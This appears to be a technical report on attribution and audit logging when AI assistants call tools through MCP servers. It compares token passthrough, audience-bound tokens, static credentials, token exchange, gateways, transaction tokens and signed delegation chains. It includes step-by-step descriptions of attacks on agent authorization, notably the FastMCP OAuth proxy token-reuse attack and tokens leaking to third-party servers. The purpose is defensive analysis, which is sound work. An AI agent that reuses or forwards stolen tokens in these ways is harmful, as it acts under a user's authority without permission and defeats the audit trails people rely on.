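The client ID identifies the program that made the call but not the assistant that requested it. The file store must also record that ID, or the attribution is lost. Nextcloud MCP Server's *Audience Validation Setup*, a guide to connecting assistants to the file and calendar software Nextcloud, describes a token whose `azp` (authorized party) claim names the MCP server. The same guide describes a "weak audit trail" for background jobs, because requests appear to come directly from the user. Both statements can be true if Nextcloud records the user but not `azp`.

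Next, suppose that Alice also connects a report generator to files-mcp. Files-mcp has one fixed client ID at the file store's authorization server and uses it for both programs:

```
14:02:08 delete Q3-draft   sub=alice client_id=files-mcp jti=c25e1b08 ip=198.51.100.7 ua=files-mcp/1.4
14:02:09 delete Q2-summary sub=alice client_id=files-mcp jti=e6a90f13 ip=198.51.100.7 ua=files-mcp/1.4
```

The assistant caused the first deletion and the report generator caused the second. The token IDs differ only because files-mcp obtained a separate token for each client. If it kept one file-store token per user, the identity fields would not distinguish the two programs.

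Fixed client IDs can also make the agent harder to identify at the first hop. Where an authorization server does not support open registration, the June 2025 rules of the Model Context Protocol let developers build a client ID into the MCP client, or let users enter one they registered themselves. Every copy of the assistant shares the same built-in ID. If Alice registered her own ID, an investigator can trace it to her registration, but only with the authorization server's records.

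The consent flow in the Nextcloud guide is a more extreme example. The assistant opens the user's browser with the client ID `nextcloud-mcp-server`, so the consent screen shows a request to approve the MCP server. The resulting token names the MCP server, regardless of which assistant started the login.

In the third configuration, the assistant runs several sub-agents behind one MCP client. Cleanup-agent deletes Q3-draft and dedupe-agent deletes old-logo:

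```
14:02:08 delete Q3-draft sub=alice client_id=files-mcp jti=c25e1b08 ip=198.51.100.7 ua=files-mcp/1.4
14:02:31 delete old-logo sub=alice client_id=files-mcp jti=c25e1b08 ip=198.51.100.7 ua=files-mcp/1.4
```

Both sub-agents use the assistant's token for files-mcp, which has the right audience, so files-mcp accepts both calls and logs desk-assistant twice. The token ID at the file store is the same for both calls because files-mcp reuses its second token for a few minutes. An audience check can't recover the sub-agents' names because the assistant never sent them. If the assistant gave each sub-agent its own MCP client and client ID, files-mcp could log which sub-agent called, though Alice might have to approve each one. The file store would still log only files-mcp.

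For the fourth configuration, the authorization server issues one token for both services:

```
"aud": ["files-mcp", "example-files"]

14:02:08 delete Q3-draft sub=alice client_id=desk-assistant jti=d08f52a6 ip=198.51.100.7 ua=files-mcp/1.4
```

Apart from the token ID, this log entry matches the passthrough entry, and desk-assistant appears to be the caller. Tokens for several services also make permissions harder to define. Bertocci advises authorization servers to ensure that each scope in such a token clearly belongs to one service. A scope called "delete" would leave it unclear whether Alice had approved deletions by the file store, by files-mcp or by both.

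Finally, files-mcp may use a static credential, a long-lived key that its operator placed in its configuration. The MCP audience check covers the token that arrives from the assistant, not this key. The entry depends on whose key it is:

```
personal token:   14:02:08 delete Q3-draft user=alice          ip=198.51.100.7 ua=files-mcp/1.4
service account:  14:02:08 delete Q3-draft user=svc-files-mcp  ip=198.51.100.7 ua=files-mcp/1.4
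```

A personal token identifies Alice but not the program making the call. If her colleague Bob uses the same server, the file store logs his deletions under her name too. An MCP server for the team chat program Mattermost likewise uses one bot token or personal token for every call by default, so all tool calls act as a single identity, according to mcp-server-mattermost's *Authentication*.

When the server uses a service account, the log shows the server but not the user. The result is much the same if files-mcp obtains a JWT on its own behalf, because the subject and the client ID then both identify files-mcp, not Alice.

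The Nextcloud project tried this second arrangement and rejected it. Nextcloud MCP Server's *OAuth Impersonation Investigation Findings* (2025) explains that such tokens caused Nextcloud to create a user account called `service-account-nextcloud-mcp-server`, which broke the audit trail. An older part of the same document recommends a dedicated account for background work because it is easier to audit. Both judgements are reasonable, because a dedicated account makes the server's actions easy to find, but an investigator can't tell from them which user the server was working for.

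The connection between the assistant and the MCP server can also use a static credential. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has a beta option in which an organisation's owner enters a key once and Claude sends it with every call. An MCP server that relies on the key alone can't distinguish between employees, so it can't record which of them made a call, even in its own log.

The table lists the parties that the file store can identify from the credential, leaving aside the source address and user agent.

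| Configuration | Alice | files-mcp | desk-assistant | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate token for files-mcp | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One fixed client ID for all MCP clients | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Several sub-agents behind one MCP client | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One token with both audiences | Yes | No | Yes, as the apparent caller | No |
| Static credential, personal token | Yes | No | No | No |
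| Static credential, service account | No | Yes | No | No |

### How the Nextcloud MCP server replaced passthrough

Nextcloud MCP Server's *ADR-005* (2025), a design record updated on 5 November, gives the project's reasons for choosing between several of these configurations. The server's default mode had accepted tokens issued for the MCP server and sent them directly to Nextcloud. The developers called this a critical vulnerability. They removed the mode without a migration period because the server's OAuth support was still experimental.

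Two modes replaced it. In the new default, the authorization server issues a token that names both the MCP server and Nextcloud. The MCP server checks that the token names it, then uses the same token at Nextcloud. In the optional mode, the token names only the MCP server, which exchanges it for a second token that names Nextcloud.

The developers expected a fresh exchange to take 50–100 milliseconds. The server keeps the exchanged token for up to five minutes, and they expected reusing it to take about 1 millisecond. Since a language model typically takes 2–10 seconds to respond, they estimated that a fresh exchange would add 1–2% to the total request time. Their figures give a wider range, from about 0.5% (50 milliseconds on top of 10 seconds) to 5% (100 milliseconds on top of 2 seconds). These are estimates, and the project's checklist still listed performance benchmarks as unfinished.

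Even a 5% delay seems a weak reason to make the exchange optional, but compatibility is a stronger one. The Nextcloud MCP Server investigation found that Nextcloud's own login app supported neither token exchange nor tokens issued to a program acting on its own behalf. Token exchange worked with Keycloak, a separate open-source authorization server, but only after the developers found a missing setting.

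The record's claim of "full compliance" with the MCP guidance on token passthrough is defensible, because the guidance defines passthrough to cover only tokens that the server has not validated, and the Nextcloud MCP server does validate them. A code comment in Nextcloud MCP Server's *Unified Token Verifier for ADR-005 Token Audience Validation* rules out passthrough but adds that "Token reuse IS allowed for multi-audience tokens".

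The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules are stricter, calling for "a separate token" at the upstream API with no exception for a token with two audiences. On that wording, only the optional exchange mode complies. The word "separate" leaves little room to allow a two-audience token on the grounds that Nextcloud is an intended recipient and nobody is misusing it, though that is a fair point about security.

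The new default also changed less than the record suggests. As in the removed mode, the MCP server accepts tokens that name it and forwards them to Nextcloud. It deliberately leaves Nextcloud to check that the tokens name Nextcloud too. Yet the Nextcloud MCP Server setup guide describes that check as optional and off by default in the Nextcloud app that validates the tokens. With the check off, Nextcloud would accept a token that names only the MCP server, as it did in the removed mode.

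The default mode doesn't solve the attribution problem either. The record lists "audit trail confusion" as a threat and, according to the record, different audience claims will identify the context of each service. In the default mode, however, both services receive the same token, with the same audiences, user, client ID and token ID. Nextcloud can therefore identify only the client whose ID the assistant used to request the token. That is the assistant itself if it used its own client ID, or the MCP server if it used the server's, as in the setup guide.

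Every token meant for this mode has both audiences, so anyone who copies one from the MCP server can call Nextcloud directly. This counts against the record's other argument, that a token with both audiences is harder to steal.

The project has since dropped both modes. In February 2026, Nextcloud MCP Server's *ADR-022* (2026) proposed replacing them with app passwords, which Nextcloud issues for individual programs. By March, the project's description, reproduced in Claude Code Marketplaces' *Nextcloud*, stated that the server no longer supported OAuth tokens for access to Nextcloud because Nextcloud had never merged the required changes. Assistants still log in to the MCP server with OAuth, but the server then uses each user's app password to access Nextcloud.

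This arrangement ends token forwarding but uses a static credential on the second hop. Nextcloud names the app password after the user-agent string in the request for it, for example "Nextcloud MCP Server (user:alice)". Alice can see this name in her security settings and revoke the password. The name would help an investigator only if Nextcloud also recorded which app password each call used. Even then, it would not identify the assistant or a sub-agent.

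App passwords also have no scopes. Each one lets the MCP server do everything Alice can do in Nextcloud, and only the server's own code limits it to the actions she approved.

### What the rule does achieve

Audience-bound tokens limit the damage from theft because other services reject them, as intended in the IETF standard on resource indicators. If ten services at Alice's company accept the audience "company-apis", a stolen token with that audience may work at all ten. A stolen token for files-mcp alone works directly at only that service, although the thief can still use whatever tools the service offers. The restriction also leaves an investigator with fewer logs to search for signs of misuse.

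The rule also lets the MCP server identify its caller, since it has to examine the token to check the audience. LiteLLM's *MCP OAuth Passthrough* shows the difference in a gateway, a program that sits between assistants and MCP servers. In one mode, the gateway forwards the client's token without authenticating the caller, so it doesn't know who the caller is, and the documentation lists the audit data as "Not recorded". In another, the gateway authenticates the caller first, then forwards a separate token that the caller sends alongside its login.

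A server that identifies its caller must still log that identity. In the code in the Nextcloud MCP Server record of November 2025, after a successful check, the server logs that the audience is valid and the token can be used directly. The message omits both the user and the client ID. When the server finds a recently checked token in its cache, it writes only a debug message, which many installations would not keep.

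Nextcloud MCP Server's app-password proposal would log more. It lists nine kinds of event, including each use of an app password and each decision to allow or refuse a tool call. A refusal entry would contain the user ID, the tool's name and the missing permissions. From that entry, an investigator could tell that someone acting for Alice had tried to delete a file without permission, but would also need the client ID to identify the assistant.

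The server has to check the token on every call. According to NewReleases' *github cbcoutinho/nextcloud-mcp-server v0.168.0*, the server's app-password mode had used the OAuth token's permissions to decide which tools to show, and that release began enforcing them on each tool call. If a server checks the token only when an assistant connects or lists the tools, its log may show who connected but not who made a particular call later.

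With two tokens, there can also be two records to join, one at files-mcp and one at the file store. The join is easiest if files-mcp logs the ID of the token it received next to the ID of the token it obtained. The authorization server's record of an exchange is a weaker substitute because it links tokens, not calls. With a five-minute cache and a call every ten seconds, one exchange covers about 30 calls, which the investigator has to separate by file name and time. A successful join traces a call from the file store through files-mcp to desk-assistant, but the sub-agent's name can come only from the assistant's own records.

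## Do deployed MCP servers follow the rule, and why do some developers reject it?

No reliable figure exists for how many deployed MCP servers forward their clients' tokens. The only direct estimate is 0.54%, or about 78 of the 14,353 servers scanned in *Same Name, Different Server*, described earlier. The share is probably higher among servers that handle user tokens, because a server that receives no token has none to forward. If one in ten of the scanned servers received user tokens, the same 78 would make up 5.4% of those that could break the rule. A scanner can also miss forwarding that happens inside a library instead of in the server's own code.

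Other studies measure how servers authenticate their clients, which helps to show how many could forward a user's token, but not how many do.

### What studies of live servers measured

The most detailed of these studies is *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026). They used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, to find 28,715 addresses with signs of MCP. A script then sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. A manual check of 100 of these found one that was not an MCP server.

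Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29.00% used static tokens or API keys. The open servers do not break the MCP rules, because authorization is optional, and they normally receive no user token to forward. Most of the open servers that the researchers looked at were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

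The researchers then looked for OAuth servers they could test from start to finish. Of the 2,428 they had found, 1,118 advertised open registration, which lets a test program sign itself up. They removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to need no login, 7 that behaved abnormally and 573 they could not test. That left 119, or 4.9% of the OAuth servers.

Those 119 servers are not a random sample. The selection favoured servers that let strangers register and excluded 316 because they had strict company access controls. Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw on every server they tested, but this may not hold for the other 2,309.

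The 119 servers had 325 confirmed flaws in total. On 114 of them, an anonymous program could register any redirect address, including an attacker's. 81 servers did not properly enforce PKCE, which protects against stolen login codes, and 72 did not show users the redirect address before they approved access. The counts for the individual flaw types add up to 335, ten more than the stated total, but this does not affect the main finding.

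The nine flaw types do not include token passthrough, and the study's method could not have detected it. The researchers recorded the traffic of their client, Visual Studio Code's Copilot, but a forwarded token travels between the MCP server and the service behind it.

The study contains indirect evidence that some servers follow the rule. Of the 119 servers, 81 had a second authorization hop, in which the MCP server acts as an OAuth client of another service. For example, a server for the note-taking service Notion obtains a Notion token to call Notion's API. A server that forwarded its client's token would not need this step, so most of the 81 probably use separate tokens. The other 38 may use a static key, forward their clients' tokens or run as part of the service they give access to.

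The figures vary widely depending on which servers a study examines. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 internet-facing servers and found that 380, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger study. Many of the static tokens it documented were predictable or empty.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), published by the security company Astrix, reports that about 53% of open-source servers used static API keys or access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. These figures can be less informative than they seem. Astrix's researchers downloaded the README files (introductory pages for users) of 5,205 popular GitHub repositories and had a language model classify them. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages probably describe about 3,600 servers. The model could not identify the credential type for 26.4%. Astrix also sells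 credential management for AI agents and promotes its products in the same post.

The sample probably also over-represents servers that people run on their own machines, because one of the search terms was the name of Claude's desktop configuration file. Under MCP, such servers should take credentials from their environment, so even if many of them use static keys, that does not show that developers broke the rule.

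Bug reports cannot fill the gap either. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* draws on 833 confirmed fault threads from 473 repositories, but it includes only closed threads. Token forwarding that works and that nobody has reported would not appear among them.

### Passthrough that no developer chose

A server can forward tokens even if its developer never decided that it should. FastMCP, an open-source Python library for building MCP servers, had two faults of this kind.

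One affected `from_openapi()`, a function that turns a machine-readable description of an API into a set of MCP tools. Suppose the developer of files-mcp uses it to create tools for the file store and configures a service-account key for the calls. According to Aikido (2026), a security company that tracks software vulnerabilities, versions up to 3.0.1 copied the client's authorization header onto the outgoing request, which overwrote the configured key. If the file store accepted Alice's token, its log entry would change as follows (the lines are illustrative):

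```
with the configured key:  14:02:08 delete Q3-draft user=svc-files-mcp
with the copied header:   14:02:08 delete Q3-draft sub=alice client_id=desk-assistant
```

Nothing the developer wrote would have caused this change. If the file store rejected the token, the call would fail, and the developer would at least have an error to investigate.

Some developers wanted servers to forward each client's authorization header. In *Can't pass per-request headers like Authorization using from_openapi*, a developer asks for a way to do this because the function's fixed headers did not work with several users. The library's maintainers corrected the unintended forwarding in version 3.0.2.

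The other fault affected tools that call a second MCP server. Suppose a tool in files-mcp asks translate-mcp, run by another company, to translate a file name. The developer gives the library only the address of translate-mcp. According to Aikido, versions 3.0.0 to 3.2.3 of the library added the incoming authorization header to the outgoing connection, so translate-mcp would receive Alice's token for files-mcp.

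If translate-mcp checks the token's audience, it refuses the request. If it needs no login, it may ignore the token, and the tool works. The developer then has no sign that Alice's token has reached another company, which could use it at files-mcp until it expires. FastMCP's *Changelog* (2026) lists the fix in version 3.2.4, released on 14 April 2026. The release notes, *v3.2.4*, explain that a header meant for one server could previously leak to another.

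Only servers whose tools made such outgoing calls were exposed, so we can't tell from the number of FastMCP installations how many servers forwarded tokens.

A separate fault in the library made the audience check unreliable. FastMCP's OAuth proxy lets an MCP server use an outside login service while issuing its own tokens to clients. GitHub's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026) explains that the proxy ignored the client's `resource` parameter and derived the audience of every token from a base address in its own configuration. An attacker could exploit this as follows:

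1. The attacker sets up an MCP server and lists the honest server's proxy as its authorization server.
2. Alice connects to the attacker's server, and her client sends her to the proxy to log in.
3. Her client requests a token for the attacker's server, but the proxy issues one whose audience is the honest server.
4. Her client gives the token to the attacker's server, which uses it at the honest server.

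In the test described in the advisory, the honest server accepted the stolen token. The server could check the token's audience correctly and still accept it, because the proxy had put the wrong address in the audience field. The consent screen showed the honest server's name, which might have made Alice suspicious. Version 2.14.2 fixed the fault.

Differences between login services make the check even harder. According to the FastMCP changelog, tokens from Amazon's Cognito service have no audience claim, so the library checks their client ID instead. The client ID does not show which service should accept the token. The same release also changed the audience check for Microsoft Azure tokens, which broke the default configuration, and the maintainers fixed it the next day.

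Defaults can also prevent passthrough. Envoy AI Gateway, a program that routes requests between AI applications and other services, creates a new request for each call to an MCP server and does not copy the client's headers unless an administrator configures it to. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found a similar effect for authentication. Every server hosted by the platform Smithery required a token, while 35% of servers hosted elsewhere did not. The group hosted elsewhere apparently had only about 20 servers, but the result fits the study's explanation that the platform's settings mattered more than individual operators' choices.

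### The case for validated passthrough

Some developers think the rule is wrong. *MCP's Identity Crisis*, a November 2025 essay by a developer writing as peteski22, argues that servers should be allowed to forward a token once they have checked it. The essay calls this "validated passthrough".

In its sample code, the server checks the token's issuer, expiry time and audience, then sends the same token to the API behind it. The token's audience must be that API, not the MCP server. In Alice's case, files-mcp would accept a token issued for example-files and forward it to the file store.

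This is safer than forwarding tokens without a check. Files-mcp would reject forged tokens, expired tokens and tokens for unrelated services, including the calendar app's token in the earlier example. It could also log Alice's name and the assistant's client ID. However, it would still accept a stolen token for the file store, and the file store's log would still show desk-assistant as the caller.

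### Gateways already forward tokens

The essay points out that API gateways from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and widely used programs such as Kong and Envoy, already check tokens and forward them. The same organisation often runs both the gateway and the API behind it, so it can decide that one token should cover both and compare their logs when something goes wrong.

Commercetools, which makes software for online shops, adopted this arrangement for its MCP server in June 2026. If a remote request came without a token, the old version used the server's own credentials, so anyone who could reach the server could act with its authority. The new version requires each client to send a commercetools access token and forwards it to the company's API. commercetools (2026) presents this as a security improvement, which it is compared with the old version. The credential that the API receives also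 now identifies the caller instead of the server. But the MCP rule forbids this forwarding, and the API needs some other field to show that a request came through the MCP server.

The comparison with gateways is weaker when different companies run the MCP server and the API, which is common in MCP. An MCP server also usually does more than a gateway, because it turns a tool call into a new request. If files-mcp shortens a file name by mistake, the file store's operator needs to know that files-mcp wrote the request.

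Another question in the essay is why anyone would trust an MCP server with a user's data but not with a token. One reason is that a tool call may reveal one file name, while a token may give access to a whole account until it expires. But this does not fully justify the ban, because a server that follows the rule also holds a token for the file store. The difference is that the authorization server issued that token to files-mcp, so it can narrow the token's permissions or refuse to issue another, and the log can identify files-mcp.

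The gateway argument therefore holds where one organisation controls both services and records the extra hop in another way, but it does not support forwarding tokens between companies.

### Unattended jobs and closed networks

Another objection concerns jobs that run unattended, such as a nightly data transfer. The essay criticises a proposed MCP feature in which the server refuses a call and returns the address of a login page, because a nightly job cannot open that page in a browser.

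This is a valid objection to requiring a login at the moment of the call, but the ban on passthrough does not require one. Envoy AI Gateway lists token exchange and client credentials as alternatives that work without a browser. With client credentials, a program logs in under its own identity and gets a token with fixed permissions. FastMCP version 4 added client-credentials authentication for callers that are not acting for a user.

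Passthrough also needs a valid token to forward. If Alice's token expires at 15:00, a job at 03:00 cannot use it. A company's identity system could issue a new token to the job, but it could also issue one for the MCP server. If the job uses client credentials instead, it appears in the log under its own name, which is accurate for routine maintenance but leaves out Alice if the job is working for her.

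Closed networks are a harder case. In the essay's example, a company runs an MCP server for the payment service Stripe. The server can reach Stripe's API, but the company's network blocks both the server and employees from Stripe's login service. Instead, a central identity system obtains tokens from Stripe and distributes them to internal programs.

The company could allow the server to contact the login service, but many security teams would have good reasons not to. If the central system obtains the token instead, it needs a way to deliver it to the MCP server. The MCP rules require a separate token for the API but do not define a way to deliver it, so the objection correctly identifies a gap in the protocol.

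To fill this gap, peteski22 proposes an optional `upstream_identity` field for the credential that the API needs. The client could then send a token meant for the MCP server in the ordinary authorization header, which would let the server identify its caller. The design would still conflict with the rule that a server must not accept or transmit tokens meant for other services. Stripe's log would also show the program that obtained the token, which is probably the central identity system, rather than the MCP server.

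### What enterprise-managed authorization solves

MCP has since gained an official extension that lets companies manage access centrally. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced on 18 June 2026 that the extension was stable. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it builds on a draft OAuth standard.

Suppose Alice's employer uses the extension for files-mcp. The process in Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* would be:

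1. Alice logs in to her assistant through her employer's identity provider, the service that manages staff accounts. The assistant stores proof of her login.
2. The assistant asks the identity provider to exchange this proof for a special token called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG).
3. The identity provider checks whether company policy lets Alice use files-mcp. If it does, it issues the ID-JAG.
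4. The assistant sends the ID-JAG to the authorization server for files-mcp, which returns an access token.
5. The assistant uses that token to call files-mcp.

Alice does not have to approve each server separately, and an administrator can withdraw her access centrally. Employees no longer need to visit a separate login page for every MCP server, which answers part of the closed-network objection, but the assistant must still be able to reach each server's authorization server.

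The extension's process ends when the assistant calls files-mcp. It does not define how files-mcp gets a token for the file store, so it does not replace passthrough on that second hop. The process also starts with a user logging in, so it does not provide an identity for a job that has no user.

Support is still limited. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and the Model Context Protocol announcement lists Claude and Visual Studio Code among the clients. The Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase servers supported it, and Slack was still adding support. Clients and servers have to enable the extension themselves.

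The announcement also promises a single audit trail for access decisions. That trail can show that Alice's assistant was allowed to use files-mcp, but an investigator would still need the logs of individual tool calls to find out whether the assistant deleted Q3-draft.

### Does the ban push developers to static credentials?

The essay also argues that developers who are forbidden to forward tokens will put long-lived keys in their servers' configurations instead. It cites official servers from Grafana, GitHub and Stripe that received such keys at startup. As the static-credential examples above showed, logs of requests made with these keys may omit the user or the program, so banning token forwarding could make attribution worse if developers respond this way.

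However, static credentials were common before the ban. Skverer recalls that almost all of the sample servers released with MCP in November 2024 used them. In April 2025, Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* described the same practice in servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps. The MCP maintainers introduced the ban in June 2025, so it cannot be why developers started using static credentials.

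Trail of Bits gives a simpler reason. Many MCP tools need keys because not every service behind them supports OAuth. Letting servers forward OAuth tokens would not help in those cases. The Nextcloud MCP server's move to app passwords, described earlier, is an example.

The ban may still discourage developers from replacing static keys they already use. A server with one key for all users is easy to build, while a server that obtains a separate token for each user has to manage logins, store tokens securely and renew them. The essay is right that this is a lot of work for the developer of a small MCP server, though nobody has measured how many developers chose static keys for this reason.

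The extra work also gives developers more chances to make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that 18 of the 81 servers with a second authorization hop (22%) had flaws specific to that hop. On one server for managing databases, an attacker could alter an address stored in the login request. If a victim followed the altered link and approved access, the server sent the resulting login code to the attacker, who could take over the victim's account. A shared library would save developers from writing this code, but the FastMCP faults show that a mistake in such a library can affect many servers.

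## Which designs carry the agent's identity across every hop?

With audience-bound tokens, the file store can log Alice and files-mcp but not the agents behind the request. Several designs are meant to add the missing names, and this section compares them using one request. Desk-assistant gives part of Alice's task to cleanup-agent, which calls files-mcp, which calls the file store to delete Q3-draft. A complete log entry at the file store would identify Alice and all three programs. The comparison also covers whom the file store must trust for those names, what happens if one program does not take part, and how mature each design was in late 2026. The tokens and log lines are again illustrative.

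### Token exchange with a recorded actor

With token exchange, the authorization server can name the requesting program in an actor claim each time it issues a new token. RFC 8693 lets these claims nest, with the newest actor on the outside. If all three programs take part, the file store receives this token:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "example-files",
  "act": { "sub": "files-mcp",
    "act": { "sub": "cleanup-agent",
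      "act": { "sub": "desk-assistant" } } }
}
```

Its log entry can then include the whole chain:

```
14:02:08 delete Q3-draft sub=alice act=files-mcp,cleanup-agent,desk-assistant
```

The file store needs only the authorization server's signature to check these names, so it has to trust that server completely. The agents sign nothing themselves, and anyone who broke into the server could put any name in the chain.

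If cleanup-agent uses desk-assistant's token without exchanging it, the chain lists only files-mcp and desk-assistant. The signature is still valid, and nothing in the token shows that cleanup-agent is missing.

The authorization server may also omit the actor claim, which helps explain a disagreement between two recent papers. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, writes that token exchange produces a new token "with no record of the original authorization chain". Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that nested actor claims are such a record, and that a related claim, `may_act`, can restrict who may act for whom. Muruaga is right about what the standard allows, but Prakash's description fits a deployment whose server omits the actor claim.

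The IETF published RFC 8693 in January 2020, so its specification is the most mature of these designs. Support is uneven, though. The Nextcloud developers, for example, found that their login app could not exchange tokens. The standard also treats earlier actors as information only, so the file store may log desk-assistant's name but should not base an access decision on it.

### A central gateway

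A company can also send every tool call through one gateway that authenticates the caller and keeps the log. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes one that a company runs in production in front of dozens of MCP servers. Before the company built it, each team had chosen its own authentication method. Finding out who had used a tool, and for whom, meant comparing incompatible logs from a dozen systems.

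When an agent acts for a user, the gateway relies on token exchange. Desk-assistant first gets a token for Alice from the company's login service, with the assistant's client ID as the audience. It then exchanges this token for one meant for the gateway. In the new token, the login service keeps Alice as the subject and adds the assistant as the actor.

During the trade, the login service must check that the first token's audience is the assistant. Kumar and colleagues say the most common misconfiguration is to check for the gateway's name instead. This mistake is easy to make because the assistant is requesting a token for the gateway. The misconfigured service would reject valid tokens, and an administrator might respond by turning the check off. The assistant could then trade a token that Alice had given to her calendar app, and the log would show her delegating to the assistant when she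 had only logged in to the calendar.

What the file store logs depends on the credential that the gateway uses there. If the file store accepts delegated tokens, its entry can include both Alice and the assistant. Some services accept only a service account, and the two logs then differ:

```
gateway:        14:02:07 delete_file Q3-draft user=alice run_as=svc-files
example-files:  14:02:08 delete Q3-draft user=svc-files
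```

The gateway checks that Alice is entitled to act through the service account before using it. Without that check, any user who could reach the tool would gain all the account's permissions, which is the confused deputy problem again.

Kumar and colleagues say that longer chains work automatically because each agent adds one level of nesting. An agent can add its level only if it has its own identity at the login service and makes its own exchange. If cleanup-agent works inside the assistant's session, the gateway logs the assistant instead.

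The company has to trust the gateway more than any other component, because it stores users' tokens and the keys to services and also writes the log that investigators would use to detect misuse of those credentials. If people can reach an MCP server without going through the gateway, the log won't include those requests. Kumar and colleagues found it harder to get every team to use the gateway than to implement the cryptography.

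They also report that one query of the gateway's log was enough to answer a security reviewer who asked what every agent had done for every user in the previous month. This is one company's account of its own system and includes no measurement of how often the log identified the right agent, but it shows that a company can run the design at scale.

### Transaction tokens

The IETF's OAuth working group is developing a token for requests that pass through many services in one organisation. It works within a trust domain, a group of systems with common security policies. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, set out a process that would look like this if Alice's employer ran both files-mcp and the file store:

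1. Files-mcp receives a request with an ordinary access token.
2. It authenticates to the domain's transaction token service and trades the access token for a transaction token.
3. The service signs a token that contains Alice's identifier, a unique transaction ID (`txn`) and the name of the program that asked for it (`req_wl`). It can add details such as the file's name and the caller's network address.
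4. Files-mcp sends the transaction token to the file store in a separate header.
5. If the file store calls another internal service, it must pass the token on unmodified.

The last step resembles the token passthrough that MCP forbids, but the forwarded token describes one transaction and normally lasts for minutes at most. A program must not use it as an access token or to prove its own identity, which requires another credential.

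Transaction IDs could settle the case of the two "budget" deletions, which the investigator could not match because the file store's entries had no identifier for the individual call. If files-mcp gets a transaction token for each request, the logs become:

```
files-mcp      14:03:11.940 req=44 delete_file budget txn=5c1
files-mcp      14:03:11.940 req=45 delete_file budget txn=8e7
example-files  14:03:12.500 delete budget version=8 sub=alice req_wl=files-mcp txn=8e7
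example-files  14:03:12.500 delete budget version=7 sub=alice req_wl=files-mcp txn=5c1
```

Version 7, Alice's only good copy, disappeared because of request 44. The assistant's own trace shows that request 44 came from dedupe-agent.

The file store's entry still does not contain dedupe-agent's name. The `req_wl` field identifies only the program that requested the token, and services that pass the token on add nothing to it. A program can request a replacement token. The replacement must preserve the chain of earlier requesters, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues do not specify how.

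*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual proposal, would add two more fields, `actor` for the agent that performs the action and `principal` for the person or system that started it. With these, the entry could identify both dedupe-agent and Alice. A May version keeps the existing token types and procedures, so a company that already uses transaction tokens would have less to change.

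Every service in the domain has to trust the transaction token service and the programs that supply the token's contents. A program without an incoming token may send an unsigned description of the user, for example to start a scheduled job. The token service decides which programs may do this, and a mistake in that policy could let a compromised program start transactions in Alice's name.

If files-mcp leaves out the transaction token, a file store that requires one will refuse the call, so the gap is visible. If the file store treats the token as optional, the deletion succeeds and the link is lost. The token is not valid at a file store that belongs to another company. Tulshibagwale and colleagues refer to a separate draft for carrying the information across domains.

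Version 11 of the transaction token draft appeared on 30 July 2026. By late August, the working group had reached consensus and planned to submit it in December to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves IETF standards. *Implementation Status of OAuth Identity Chaining and Transaction Tokens* (Agnihotri, 2026) reports an open-source implementation of both this draft and the draft for crossing domains. The design is therefore close to becoming a standard, but companies that adopt it now are implementing a draft.

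### Horton: an answer from 2007

*Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (Miller, Donnelley and Karp, 2007) proposes Horton, a protocol that passes on authority and records responsibility together. Horton builds on capabilities, whose use alone does not show who is responsible. It gives each relationship its own pair of intermediaries, a proxy on the caller's side and a stub on the receiver's side. Each stub has an assigned caller, whom the receiver holds responsible for every request that arrives through it.

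Suppose desk-assistant has such a connection to the file store and wants cleanup-agent to have one too. With the names from Alice's case, the steps are:

1. The assistant sends cleanup-agent a message that includes its reference to the file store. The assistant's proxy intercepts the message.
2. The proxy asks the file store to prepare access for cleanup-agent, which it identifies by a cryptographic key.
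3. The file store creates a new stub and assigns responsibility for it to cleanup-agent. It seals the reference to this stub so that only cleanup-agent can open it.
4. The assistant delivers the sealed reference but cannot use it.
5. Cleanup-agent's side opens the reference, verifies that it came from the file store and creates a new proxy.
6. Cleanup-agent deletes the draft through this proxy, and the file store logs cleanup-agent as responsible.

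The file store took part in the introduction, so it can also record who made it:

```
14:01:56 desk-assistant introduces cleanup-agent
14:02:08 delete Q3-draft responsible=cleanup-agent
```

Including Alice and files-mcp would require the same kind of introduction on their hops. If the assistant skips the introduction and relays cleanup-agent's requests over its own connection, the file store attributes those requests to the assistant. That attribution is incomplete but fair, because the assistant chose to act for another program under its own name.

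The file store needs evidence that cleanup-agent is a separate party, because an assistant could otherwise attribute its own actions to an invented sub-agent. It doesn't need a central server to certify the chain. Horton is a research design that neither OAuth nor MCP has adopted, and a web service would have to add a mechanism for introductions to use it.

### Signed chains and narrowing tokens

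Horton needs the file store's help with each new delegation. In the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), described by Prakash, an agent can delegate by adding a signed block to a token, without contacting a server. Each block identifies the next agent, limits what it may do and includes a reason. For Alice's request, the chain could be:

```
block 0  signed by Alice's system   read and delete
block 1  signed by desk-assistant   to cleanup-agent, delete only, "remove leftover drafts"
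block 2  signed by cleanup-agent    to files-mcp, delete only, "delete Q3-draft"
```

The file store checks every signature and rejects the token if a later block grants more than an earlier one. It can then log all the parties and even the instruction that led to the deletion:

```
14:02:08 delete Q3-draft root=alice via=desk-assistant,cleanup-agent,files-mcp reason="delete Q3-draft"
```

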